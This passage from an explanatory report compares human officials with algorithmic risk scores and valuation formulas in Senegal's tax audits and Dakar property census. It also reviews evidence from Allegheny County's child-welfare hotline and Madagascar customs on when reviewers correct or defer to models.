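| First 2025 version | 18 percentage points | 89% less |
| Revised version | 17 percentage points | 47% less |

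The shortfall in execution changed less than the table suggests. According to *Intelligent taxation and AI*, a summary by the International Growth Centre, a research centre that advises governments, the 18 points refer to full audits, so the comparable figure from 2022 is 12 points.

Inspectors also failed to start many of the audits they had picked themselves. In the 2022 tallies, they started 304 of the 533 full audits they had picked (57%) and 198 of the 451 that the score had picked (44%). For desk audits, the shares were only 24% and 18%. Because inspectors did not start 76% of their own desk audits, a manager could not conclude that they had rejected the model just because they did not start 82% of the score's. Only the difference between the two rates can reflect whether an inspector or the score picked the case.

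These counts are rough. The researchers counted an audit as started if the inspector had recorded at least one key piece of information about it, so an audit done but never recorded would count as not started. For the medium-taxpayer units in 2018, they counted 137 desk audits as started from a list of only 132.

The 2022 paper described its results as preliminary because they rested on partial data, and the team planned to add audit records that staff were digitising by hand. *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) lists record files dated as late as 31 May 2022, four months after that paper came out. Better records are therefore the most likely reason the finding changed from equal yields to a large shortfall. The 2022 results already contained a sign of the shortfall. Across all audits, inspectors' initial claims didn't differ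 significantly in size between the two methods, but in full audits alone they were about a third lower for the cases the score selected. The overall figure didn't show this gap because desk audits far outnumbered full audits.

The later drop from 89% to 47% is harder to explain. The abstracts of the first 2025 version and the revised one are otherwise almost identical, and neither gives a reason. The copy issued by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, has the older figures, so both sets are in circulation. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who checked the revised paper's code for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in its main text. Their check rules out an error in copying those results from the code into the paper. It can't show whether the estimate depends heavily on a few very large audits, or on how the researchers treated audits that found nothing.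 The direction of the result seems reliable, but its size is much less certain.

The abstract does not specify whether the 47% shortfall is measured across all selected cases or only completed audits. Suppose inspectors carry out 57% of the full audits they select themselves and 40% of those the score selects. If the 47% covers all selected cases, the lower completion rate alone would produce a shortfall of about 30%, and the completed audits would have found only about a quarter less. The main problem would then be getting officials to act on the score. If the 47% covers only completed audits, the score's list as a whole would have yielded about 63% less than the inspectors' list, because officials completed fewer of its audits and it also chose much less lucrative firms.

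Firm size explains some of the difference in the amount recovered. The firms inspectors picked had 50–80% more turnover than those the score picked. The score compared firms with others of similar size, so a small firm with implausible figures could rank near the top, while inspectors were very unlikely to pick firms with very low turnover. In the 2022 data, evasion as a share of turnover was about the same for both methods. The score was built to find suspicious returns, and judging it by the amount recovered favours selecting larger firms. A tax authority short of revenue may well want to target those firms, but then it should include expected revenue in the formula.

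In the 2019 programme, inspectors spent an average of 19 days on a case selected by the score and 41 days on one they selected themselves. Brockmeyer presented this as an advantage of the score in an abstract for the Norwegian School of Economics, because the amounts detected were similar at that stage. Based on later estimates, the revised paper finds the score's audits less cost-effective than the inspectors' own.

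### Third-party data and extra information

In *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the experiment's entry in a public trial registry, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2019) asked whether the right amount of discretion depends on how much third-party information exists. The 2022 results for full audits suggest that it does.

For firms without third-party data, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start the score's cases than their own, and the score's cases they did start were 11 points less likely to reveal an irregularity. For firms with such data, inspectors were almost as likely to start the score's cases as their own, and the score's cases were about 10 points more likely to reveal an irregularity. This pattern was much weaker in desk audits. Third-party data covered about 28% of taxpayers, so for most firms the score was based almost entirely on the firm's own declarations.

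This is probably the most useful finding for a manager, because it shows where a simple score can be trusted. Inspectors held back most where the score was weakest, so they may have been reacting to the quality of the cases. But cases with customs records are also easier to work on, so convenience would produce the same pattern.

The researchers tested the effect of convenience on desk audits by giving inspectors a readable spreadsheet of the merged data for one random sample of firms and a list of the three main risk indicators for another. Both samples included cases from all three selection methods. In the 2022 analysis, this help made inspectors 3.5 percentage points more likely to start an audit. It had no detectable effect on whether the audit led to an adjustment, or on the amount.

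The three indicators were in effect reason codes. They seem to have helped inspectors start more cases, but there is no sign that they helped them find anything. The extra cases may have been marginal, or the indicators may have repeated what a competent inspector would have looked up anyway.

### Expertise, effort or distrust

Bachas and colleagues say their results are consistent with inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The random desk audits offer some support for the role of expertise. In the 2022 results, desk audits selected by the score were 8 percentage points less likely to end in an adjustment than those the inspectors selected, and random ones were 15 points less likely, so the score did better than chance but worse than the inspectors. Many inspectors specialise in a sector or an area, and may know things about a firm that aren't in any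 database. But for property in Dakar, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, attribute the gap between officials and an algorithm to the officials' limited knowledge.

Choosing firms to audit is a different skill from deciding which of the firms selected by the risk score to skip. It is impossible to tell how well inspectors chose which firms to skip, because nobody audited those firms.

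Nearly three-quarters of the desk audits that inspectors started (2,071) had been on neither list. These unplanned audits led to an adjustment less often than the score's cases did, by about 13 percentage points. Some may have followed tip-offs or other urgent business. Still, the number of unplanned audits makes it hard to argue that inspectors lacked time for the score's cases, and the lower adjustment rate casts some doubt on the idea that they skipped those cases for more productive ones.

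Another possible explanation is that inspectors put less effort into the cases the score selected. An inspector who picks a firm has usually formed an idea of what is wrong with it, but has to start from nothing when the score picks the firm. The shorter time spent on the score's cases (19 days against 41) and the effect of the extra information both fit this explanation. But smaller firms also take less time to audit, and an inspector who finds nothing can stop early, so the difference in time doesn't prove that inspectors made less effort.

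Evidence from Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that the effort explanation could hold without anyone being lazy. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts there case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, because managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts and the algorithm did not. Inspectors in Senegal who chose their own desk audits were doing this matching themselves, whereas a score that ranks firms by risk doesn't account for who is able to audit them.

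Distrust is the hardest of the three to establish. The researchers had explained the formula at a workshop and handed out a note listing its indicators, so the score wasn't opaque to inspectors. Firm size doesn't explain their reluctance, since they were less likely to start cases selected by the score at almost every level of turnover, and Brockmeyer says that other observable characteristics can't explain it either. The remaining possibilities are that the firms differed in ways the data don't capture, or that inspectors were reacting to the label.

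Random cases carried the same "New methods" label as the risk score's cases, which allows a partial test of whether inspectors sifted the labelled cases on merit. If they did, they should have started a larger share of the score's cases, which were better. Across all tax centres, both kinds were 1.6 percentage points less likely to be started than the inspectors' own desk cases. In the medium-taxpayer units, the shortfall was 10 points for the score's cases and 17 for random ones, which looks more like sifting. The estimates are too imprecise to settle whether inspectors sifted on merit.

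The results from the office for lawyers, notaries and doctors are hard to square with any of the explanations. Inspectors there started 18 of the 30 full audits they had picked themselves and 10 of the 46 the risk score had picked. Fewer of the score's audits led to a claim, but those claims were much larger than the ones from the inspectors' own cases. These differences in claims may be due to chance, since only ten of the score's audits were started.

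The design measures how well each method works when inspectors know where a case came from and are free to ignore it. Most authorities would use a score this way, so the result is useful as it stands. But the design can't separate the effects of expertise, effort and distrust, because each of the score's cases differed from an inspector's own in the firm, the label and the inspector's prior knowledge at once. The audits could also make the score look better than it was if inspectors skipped its weakest cases, or worse if they put less work into the ones they carried out.

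An authority could separate these explanations with fairly few resources. Hiding the source of each case would remove any effect of the label. Giving one inspector's picks to a colleague would keep the expert choice of firm but remove the prior knowledge and the sense of ownership. The authority could also require audits of a random sample of the cases that inspectors had left undone, which is the only one of these steps that would show whether the overrides were right.

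### Corruption

A tax authority might accept a lower yield from a risk score if the score made corruption harder. An inspector who can choose which firms to audit can also agree not to audit one. Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, named corruption, misjudgment and bias as potential drawbacks of letting inspectors use their own information. But the score did not reduce corruption in the experiment.

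A possible reason is that inspectors still control most of the audit procedure after the score has selected a firm. The inspector sends the firm an initial claim, the firm responds, and the two sides usually settle on a lower amount. In full audits at the tax office for lawyers, notaries and doctors, the confirmed amount averaged 57% of the initial claim. Much of that reduction will be legitimate, as firms produce missing documents, but the negotiation leaves room for a private deal however the firm was selected. Inspectors are also free to leave cases undone, so they can offer not to audit a firm that the score selected.

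The team also surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of which had recently been audited. The International Growth Centre reports that firms rated audits selected by the score less positively than those selected by inspectors. Inspectors may have arrived at the score's audits with less idea of what to look for, which firms would notice more directly than any gain in fairness from an impersonal selection method.

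### Whether a better model would have helped

The inspectors may have outperformed the formula only because it was so simple. The researchers therefore simulated the results of a machine-learning model (a random forest, according to the paper's replication notes). They found that it would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

The simulation's result is evidence about the data available in Senegal more than about learning models, because the simulation had to learn from audits that inspectors had carried out, a problem known as selective labels. According to the 2022 paper, an earlier attempt to predict audit returns was inconclusive partly because of the same problem, and also because there were few observations and the records were noisy.

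Pakistan had better data because its authorities chose income tax audits at random for several years. Lacoste and Farooq (2025), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, used those years to estimate what an audit of each taxpayer would bring in, what it would cost, and how it would affect the tax that person paid later. They then applied their models to other years and compared the results with the authority's actual choices. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Research roundup*, model-based targeting would have produced net revenue of about $2,800 per audit, while the actual programme lost about $1,700 per audit. In Italy, a trained algorithm also improved on part of the existing audit programme, raising detected evasion by 38%.

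The Pakistani officials were also a weaker benchmark than Senegal's inspectors. It is much easier for a model to outperform a programme that loses money on each audit than inspectors who choose cases well. Senegal's inspectors beat both a formula and random selection, so there was less room for any model to improve on their choices.

The Pakistani figure also comes from past returns, so it assumes that officials would carry out the audits the model selected, which may not happen. In one Indian state, a machine-learning model accurately identified ghost firms, which exist only to issue false invoices, but the International Growth Centre reports that tax collections did not rise significantly. The audit teams lacked the resources to follow up, and the model had been trained on proxies that didn't always correspond to an offence officials could pursue.

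## The Dakar experiment on valuing property for tax

Bachas and colleagues found that Senegal's tax inspectors were better than a risk score at choosing whom to audit. When the same authority had to value houses in Dakar, the capital, two formulas did much better than its officials. But these officials were temporary staff with four days' training, not experienced inspectors, and their job was to estimate what a property would rent for.

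Knebelmann and colleagues built their experiment into Senegal's first digital census of taxable property, which ran mainly from June 2021 to April 2023. Owners owe tax each year on the rent a property earns or could earn at market prices. The rate is 8.6%, but only 3.6% on the first 1.5 million CFA francs (about $2,400) of yearly rent for an owner's main home. An owner living in a house that would rent for 3 million francs a year owes 183,000 francs, or 6.1% of the rent. The lower rate covers a smaller share of the rent on more valuable homes, so the tax code is mildly progressive.

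Market rents in Dakar are hard to find out. Most rental agreements are informal, owners rarely report sales, and there is no address system for matching records across sources. Only about 15% of owners in the study area were on the tax register, and the authority never updated a registered value between 2015 and 2023.

### Three ways to value a house

The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 properties, into two groups of 47. In the first group, officials relied on their own judgment. They asked owners or tenants about the rent, and estimated it themselves if nobody was available or the answer seemed unrealistic.

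In the second group, officials entered 18 features visible from outside, such as the number of floors, the type of fence and the state of the doors and windows. This mixed method used a formula to combine these features with the neighbourhood and the ground area measured from satellite images. The researchers also applied a remote method to the second group, which needs no input from officials. Its simpler formula uses only the neighbourhood, the built area and the number of floors.

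Neither the 268 officials nor their managers knew which method a neighbourhood would use until work there began. Nearly three-quarters of the officials worked under both methods, and the difference between the methods also held when the researchers compared each official's work under one with their work under the other.

To create a benchmark, the team hired eight certified real estate assessors, who looked at 4,916 properties from the street and estimated the rent of each. The study compares methods on the 2,289 of these properties that were in census neighbourhoods and eligible for the tax. The sample didn't depend on which properties officials chose to value, so the study avoids the problem of selective labels. For 217 fully rented properties, the assessors' estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the rents officials recorded in the census. Only one assessor saw each property, so the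 data can't show how often two assessors would have disagreed.

The researchers fitted both formulas to the assessors' valuations. In simplified form, the mixed method's formula is:

ln(value) = constant + 0.56 × ln(built area) + 0.18 × floors + feature weights + neighbourhood weight

Because the formula predicts the logarithm of the value, each input raises or lowers the value by a percentage. Doubling the built area, which is the ground area times the number of floors, raises the value by about 47%. Adding a second floor to a single-storey house raises it by about 76%, because this doubles the built area and the number of floors is also a separate input. Doors and windows in bad condition lower the value by about 20%.

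The researchers tested both formulas on valuations they had held back. The mixed formula came within 30% of the assessor's figure for 62.5% of properties, and the remote formula did so for 60.9%. The mixed formula also explained slightly more of the variation in values (adjusted R² of 0.90 against 0.86). But the researchers used features that the assessors had recorded for these tests.

### How far each method missed

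The main measure is the gap between a property's value on the new register and the assessor's value, regardless of which is higher. This gap averaged about 8.5 million francs when officials used their judgment. The mixed method reduced it by 45% and the remote method by 56%. The median property had an annual rental value of only 5.6 million francs, so large errors on expensive properties account for much of the average.

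Missing values also contributed. Only 821 of the 1,123 benchmark properties in the judgment neighbourhoods had a positive value on the register, because officials had not covered some properties and had left the value blank for others. The study counts these missing values as zero. Among properties with a value, the two formulas still reduced the gap by about 41% and 57%, so missing values explain only part of the result. They account for nearly half of the difference in the median gap.

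The errors followed a clear pattern. In the table, the effective tax rate is the tax due as a share of market rent, and all figures are medians.

| | Tax code | Officials' judgment | Mixed method | Remote method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective tax rate, cheapest fifth | 4.4% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Effective tax rate, most expensive fifth | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Registered value as a share of market value: | | | | |
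| Cheapest fifth | 100% | 83% | 123% | 124% |
| Second fifth | 100% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Middle fifth | 100% | 50% | 89% | 96% |
| Fourth fifth | 100% | 44% | 79% | 94% |
| Most expensive fifth | 100% | 23% | 60% | 87% |

Officials' judgment turned a progressive tax into a regressive one, in which owners of the most expensive properties faced less than half the rate of owners of the cheapest. Owners of similar properties also faced very different rates. The average deviation from the median rate was 143% of that median under officials' judgment, 60% under the mixed method and 46% under the remote method.

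Results depended heavily on which official handled the property. Supervisors assigned properties almost at random, so consistent differences between officials' results reflect the officials rather than the properties. These differences explain 34% of the variation in the gap when officials used their judgment, compared with 9% under the mixed method. The 34% figure is uncertain. Each official had only about five benchmark properties, so the researchers adjusted for chance differences. Without that adjustment, the share is 60%. Knebelmann and colleagues put the share at 40% in their October 2023 version.

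Total tax due was 8 billion francs in the judgment neighbourhoods. In the other neighbourhoods, it was 10.7 billion under the mixed method and 13.8 billion under the remote method, though Knebelmann had given 19.7 billion for the remote method in an earlier World Bank post. The authority based bills in these other neighbourhoods on the remote values, but owners there paid only 15% more in total than owners in the judgment neighbourhoods, so much of the extra tax went unpaid.

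### Errors in the features officials recorded

The mixed formula fitted better in testing but did worse in the field because officials recorded different features than the assessors did. For the same properties, its average gap was 2.7 million francs with the assessors' features and 4.7 million with the officials'. The remote method's average gap was 3.7 million.

Officials and assessors agreed 92% of the time on whether a property stood on a street corner, but only 71% of the time on the number of floors, often because officials misunderstood how to treat the ground floor and counted one floor too many. The two groups agreed on the quality of doors and windows in 49% of cases, and on the type of cladding in 14%. Cladding had six options that take some technical knowledge to tell apart, and mistakes about it distorted the values more than mistakes about any other feature. Recording a stone-clad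 house as having no cladding lowers its valuation by about 26%.

Some of these disagreements are matters of opinion, such as whether a door is "average" or "very good". The formula's weights reflect the assessors' opinions, so an official who was consistently stricter than the assessors would distort the values without misreading anything. The authority could instead fit the formula to the features that officials record, which would give little weight to any feature they record unreliably. The researchers did not test this.

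A fault in the tablets also left about half of the benchmark properties in the second group without data on at least one feature. The researchers filled the gaps with averages, usually from the same neighbourhood. The results hardly changed when they refitted the formula without the four features most often missing, so the fault is not the main reason the mixed method did worse.

The remote method also depended on people, because assessors supplied its floor counts. Without those counts, the share of its predictions within 30% of the assessor's value fell from 61% to 39%. It still reduced the gap by about 42% compared with officials' judgment, but it no longer outperformed the mixed method, and its tax rates varied more between properties. Senegal's tax authority has acquired satellite images that could supply accurate floor counts, but had not processed the images when the study came out.

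A reviewer who sees only the final value can't detect a wrong input, because a house recorded with one floor too many looks like a more valuable house. A reviewer with a photograph and the list of recorded features could catch that error in seconds, without knowing anything about rents. An error in the cladding would be harder to catch. In future, correcting an error in the property maps may also involve a second agency. *Foncier et fiscalité* (2026), an article on the Senegalese news site Dakaractu, reports that a decree of 4 December 2026 moves the land-mapping service out of the tax authority and provides for the two to exchange information systematically.

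### Why officials undervalued expensive houses

An official might undervalue a house in return for a bribe, or because they don't know what it is worth. To distinguish between these explanations, Knebelmann and colleagues showed 166 officials photographs of a cheap and an expensive property after the census, named the neighbourhood and asked them to estimate the monthly rent. No owner was involved and no tax bill would follow, so officials had nothing to gain from a low answer.

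The officials still undervalued the expensive house. Their median answer was 26% of the assessor's value, close to the 23% in the census for the most expensive fifth of properties. On average, their answers would have placed a house from the top fifth in the middle fifth. About half of the officials were tenants, and the average rent they paid was in the bottom 5% of market values, so they may never have needed to learn what expensive houses cost.

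One weakness of the test is that officials took it after months of entering values in the field, so someone used to writing down low figures for another reason might have done so again. But the census data also suggest that bribery wasn't the main cause. Bribery should have produced lower values when officials had met the owner, but they valued the most expensive properties at 31% of market value after a meeting and 20% without one. Other staff delivered the bills, and owners paid at treasury offices, so these officials never handled the money.

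Officials also showed bias when valuing houses from photographs. Each official heard, at random, that the owner was either employed or retired. Retirement suggests vulnerability in Senegal, and officials gave values 31% lower when the owner was retired. A second regression, which controls for the photograph shown, gives smaller reductions of about 21% for the cheap house and 14% for the expensive one. Officials clearly gave lower values when the owner was retired, but the 31% estimate is probably too high.

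In the survey, 42% of officials disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax. Under the tax code, owners with a state pension may already be exempt from part of it. An official who also lowers a retired owner's property value gives relief that the law doesn't provide, whether or not the owner is poor. In the researchers' survey of owners, retired people had slightly higher household incomes than others, and their properties were worth no less.

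### Training, experience and screening

Officials who were briefly taught about local rents valued properties no more accurately than those who weren't. Before the photograph test, the researchers showed half of the officials a chart that divided Dakar's properties into fifths and gave the average monthly rent in each, from 120,000 francs to 2.5 million. These officials had to answer two questions about the chart correctly before they could continue.

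This is weak evidence against training in general. The chart showed officials what expensive houses rent for, but not how to recognise one. An official who mistakes a top-fifth house for an ordinary one will use the wrong average. A course in which trainees value many houses and then see the assessors' figures would be a better test, but the experiment didn't include one.

Officials' valuations did not become more accurate with experience either, whether measured by days worked or properties visited, and at first the gap widened. This is unsurprising because nobody told them how far off they had been. Reviewers who never learn what happened in the cases they dismissed lack the same feedback.

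To study screening, the researchers ranked officials by accuracy and removed them one at a time, starting with the least accurate. After they removed 77 of the 197 officials, the rest were no longer significantly less accurate than the mixed method. This comparison favors the remaining officials, because the researchers selected and judged them on the same valuations, and a smaller sample makes any difference harder to detect. Tax rates under the remaining officials were still much more uneven than under the mixed method, deviating from the median rate by an average of 106%, compared with 60%.

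An authority would also struggle to pick the better valuers in advance. Officials with at least three years of higher education were 23 percentage points more likely to be in the better group, but arithmetic, memory, personality and previous work for the tax authority didn't predict accuracy. Neither did supervisors' ratings of overall performance. A manager who wanted to keep the best valuers would have needed the assessors' benchmark to identify them.

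Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that screening and training offer limited gains. This gives an authority that hopes to fix oversight through skills alone reason to doubt short courses and general ability. It doesn't show that skill is unimportant, because the figures that both formulas try to reproduce are the judgments of skilled assessors who looked at the same houses from the same streets.

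The formulas depended on that skill. When the researchers fitted them instead to rents that owners or tenants had reported in surveys, the formulas' gap was still smaller on average than the officials', but the difference was no longer statistically significant. A good formula in effect applies the judgment of eight experts to tens of thousands of houses, so an authority that adopts one needs fewer people who can value property. It still needs some, and someone has to produce new valuations when rents change.

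Expert valuations may be more affordable than they seem. The assessors' daily fee was ten times the officials' pay, and Knebelmann and colleagues say the government couldn't afford to send them to every property. But by their cost figures, fieldwork cost about 3,000 francs per property for assessors and about 3,600 for officials, because assessors covered more properties a day and officials needed close supervision. Officials also had to find out who owned each property, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that an authority could separate the two tasks and leave valuation to a few experts.

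### The cheapest homes

Officials' one advantage was in the cheapest fifth of properties, where their median valuation was 83% of market value, while both formulas overvalued by almost a quarter. Formulas of this kind tend to overvalue cheap homes. If two houses have the same size and location but one is falling apart inside, the formula gives both a similar value, and the worse one is more likely to be among the cheapest.

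The tax relief makes this overvaluation more expensive for owners. For example, a family living in a home that would rent for 1.4 million francs a year should owe 50,400 francs, because all of that value falls within the relief. If the formula overvalues the home by 24%, part of the value is taxed at the full rate and the bill rises by 47%, to about 74,300 francs.

Even for cheap homes, officials were no more accurate overall than the mixed method. Their average gap across the two cheapest fifths was about 1.5 million francs, compared with 1.1 million for the mixed method. Their errors were more often in the owner's favour. The researchers think local information, such as what an owner said about the rent, helped. When officials had met the owner of a cheap home, their median gap was almost the same as the mixed method's, but their average gap was still larger. In the photograph test, with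 no one to ask, many answers for the cheap house were close to the assessor's value, but the average was 90% too high. Both results suggest that officials' advantage came from the visit rather than from what they already knew.

Knebelmann and colleagues therefore propose that governments that particularly want to avoid overvaluing cheap homes use the remote formula to predict which properties are in the cheapest fifth, send officials to value those, and use the formula's values for the rest. They estimate that this would cost 28.4 million francs, against 16.6 million for using the remote formula everywhere. It also makes tax rates within the cheapest fifth less even, and the formula would miss 17% of the cheapest homes, whose owners would still pay too much.

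Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to overcharge a poor owner than to undercharge one. An authority could also let owners challenge a valuation and request an inspection. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that an individual inspection can override a value set by formula. Inspections on request would cost less than visiting every cheap home, but would help only owners who know their valuation is too high and are willing to challenge it.

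### Officials who never saw a prediction

Officials in the Dakar experiment never saw a formula's prediction. In half of the neighbourhoods there was none, and in the other half the tablet didn't show it. The experiment therefore measures how well officials value property and record features, but not whether they would have deferred to a wrong prediction or corrected it.

The closest evidence on whether officials could have usefully corrected the formula comes from a calculation the researchers made afterwards. They added the officials' valuations and whether the property was rented to the formula's inputs. At best, the share of predictions within 30% of the assessor's value rose from 58% to 63%, and it didn't rise among properties for which officials had entered a value. Officials' judgment therefore contained little useful information that the formula lacked, so they would have had few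 good grounds for correcting it, especially for expensive houses.

However, reviewing a value takes less knowledge than producing one. An official who can't say what a villa rents for can still see that it has two floors instead of three, or that the building on the satellite image is gone. Seeing predictions might also have taught officials what expensive houses are worth, which nothing else in their work did. But when the researchers asked officials to rank ways of obtaining accurate values, an automatic formula came second on average, just behind asking tenants and ahead of the officials' own judgment. Officials who trust a formula that much may be slow to question it.

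## Experiments on deference in customs and other public services

Neither experiment in Senegal could show whether officials notice when a model is wrong. A short search found no experiment that tested this with tax officials.

*Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the US Treasury and the IRS, reports experts' warning that auditors may be reluctant to override a model. Other work is related but does not test how officials respond to errors. *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* compares methods of explaining tax models, and Swider, in *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors*, ran an experiment on how far taxpayers rely on AI advice when they prepare their own returns.

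The closest evidence comes from other public services. How far it applies to tax depends on the stakes, how long a reviewer has for each case, how soon the correct answer becomes known, and whether the reviewer has information the model lacks.

### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the staff of its child-welfare hotline. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Two models estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely another report is. Each estimate becomes a number from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest one. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a mandatory flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss the call.

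The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating scores. Database queries had returned zeros for some inputs, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each call should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw. They left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

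The test compares calls with similar displayed scores. If workers simply followed the score, they would investigate the same share of these calls whether the score was right or wrong. But among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigations of calls whose score was too low were also better founded, since more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

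This is good evidence that workers didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they noticed its errors, because workers who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records would produce the same pattern.

Workers did change their decisions once they had the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, in a 2022 revision by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reports that the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for calls that deserved a mandatory flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. Oddly, the rate for calls that deserved a flag was about the same whether or not the flag appeared. The researchers note that most of these calls still displayed fairly high scores, and that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general.

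The revision also gives the number of calls of each kind after the tool's introduction.

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |
| Total | 932 | 10,014 | 10,946 |

The fault hid nearly 2,000 flags but created only 41 false ones, so the study provides far more evidence about missed cases than about false flags.

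Its evidence on false flags is ambiguous. According to the 2020 version, workers investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory flag but only 57% of those where the flag was wrong. They therefore overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 9 percentage points on the measure of error detection used earlier. With only 41 wrong flags, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The 2022 regressions hint at some deference. Workers were more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged call than a similar call without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

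The fault also didn't affect calls at random. The 2022 regressions compare calls that should have had the same score and adjust for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. But the odds that an investigation led to services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high, so these families were at greater risk to begin with. Some of the apparent correction of the score may therefore be a sensible response to more worrying calls.

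### What call workers had that tax reviewers may lack

Call workers could open the records system, which still held the correct data, and they had heard the caller's account, which the model did not have. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The question matters as much for a tax authority that hires auditors to work through model-selected cases.

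The tool didn't show the reasons for its scores or the input values. If it had shown "previous referrals: 0" for a family with several, a worker might have discovered the fault. But workers might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Staff can correct many scores one at a time without anyone realising that the software is broken, so an authority needs some way to collect their doubts in one place.

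The best-supported finding is probably the hardest to transfer to tax. Call workers see every call, including those with low scores, so they can catch a case that the model has underrated. A tax reviewer normally sees only the returns that a model has selected, so the reviewer's main task is to reject false flags. The hotline study has 41 cases that bear on that task.

Officials also have different information at different stages of tax work. An auditor with receipts and bank statements is like a call worker who has heard the caller and can open the file. An official who screens returns before an audit may have only the return, which the model has already processed. That official can apply legal knowledge or common sense to it, but is much less likely to find a fact that contradicts the score.

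Call workers lean towards investigating when in doubt, since a child may be hurt if they dismiss a genuine case. In tax, the cost of a missed case is lost revenue, which nobody may ever notice. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland, where officials sometimes miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended. For violent offences, judges became more lenient when the recommendation was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Tax reviewers, too, might be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other.

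Feedback is also slower in tax. A social worker visits the family after a call worker opens an investigation, whereas a tax audit may take more than a year to produce a result. The hotline data end in December 2017, when the tool displayed only a number, so they can't show how staff would respond to a newer system that writes out a persuasive reason for its score.

### Advice that fits what the reviewer expects

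Reviewers may also defer to a model selectively, accepting its advice when it matches what they already believe. Two survey experiments tested this by showing participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. But in the second experiment, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert advice.

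A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and it didn't find the selective pattern either. It took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful. The stereotype result is therefore a reason to test for the problem in tax authorities, but it doesn't prove that their officials have it.

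Selective trust doesn't have to involve ethnicity. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports that street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal directly with the public, trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. A tax inspector's judgment might be that restaurants hide cash sales. Suppose the inspector dismisses 60% of the false flags on pharmacists but only 20% of those on restaurant owners. If both groups have the same number of false flags, the inspector dismisses a respectable 40% overall, and the authority would see the problem only by calculating the rate for each trade.

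At the Allegheny hotline, workers' reliance on the score didn't differ detectably by race. They investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of 9 percentage points that predated the tool. The gap would have been 15 points if the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores. Workers kept the gap smaller by also considering things other than the score, though the comparison can't show which of the extra investigations were justified.

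Survey experiments isolate a cause better than the hotline study because researchers decide who sees which advice, but they are less like the actual job. Participants in the teacher experiments had no real file to open, and no real teacher's career depended on their answers. An auditor can ask for another document and will have to defend the result to the taxpayer.

### Better information for customs inspectors in Madagascar

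A reviewer can also fail by ignoring good advice. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues studied this in Madagascar, where importers often understate the value of their goods to pay less tax (*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, 2020).

From October 2018 to February 2019, software selected 24 high-risk import declarations at random each working day. Analysts in the customs authority's risk unit had to write detailed comments on at least 18 of them. Ideally, the analysts told the inspector what the goods should cost, cited earlier shipments and recommended specific checks. The main comparison covers 992 declarations selected for detailed comments and 4,733 others.

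The detailed comments raised the share of declarations in which inspectors reported fraud by 3.1 percentage points, from a base of 3.2%. Inspectors also scanned more containers, the upward adjustment to tax grew by 1 percentage point, and clearance took about 27% longer.

Only comments that cited a price, a weight or an earlier shipment led to more reported fraud and more tax. Vaguer comments led to more scanning but not to better results. This may explain the contrast with Senegal, where extra information had no detectable effect on what audits found. An inspector can compare a price with the declaration, whereas a risk indicator only helps the inspector decide where to look. The pattern could also arise if analysts found it easier to quote prices for obviously fraudulent shipments, but a check that used differences between the three teams of analysts gave similar results.

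The trial also tested monitoring by warning inspectors, on some randomly chosen declarations, that their work would be evaluated afterwards. They scanned more of these shipments but found no more fraud and collected no more tax. Chalendard and colleagues call this box-ticking. The threat was weak, since the customs authority announced no penalties and a national election made a change of leadership likely. Still, an authority that requires reviewers to record a check on every model-selected case should expect them to produce the records, but the requirement may achieve little else.

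Inspectors used good information less when more money was at stake. Some declarations came with a separate valuation report from GasyNet, a public-private partnership that works with customs. When an importer had declared half the value in the report, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% on ordinary declarations but by only about 10% on those with more than $10,000 of tax at stake.

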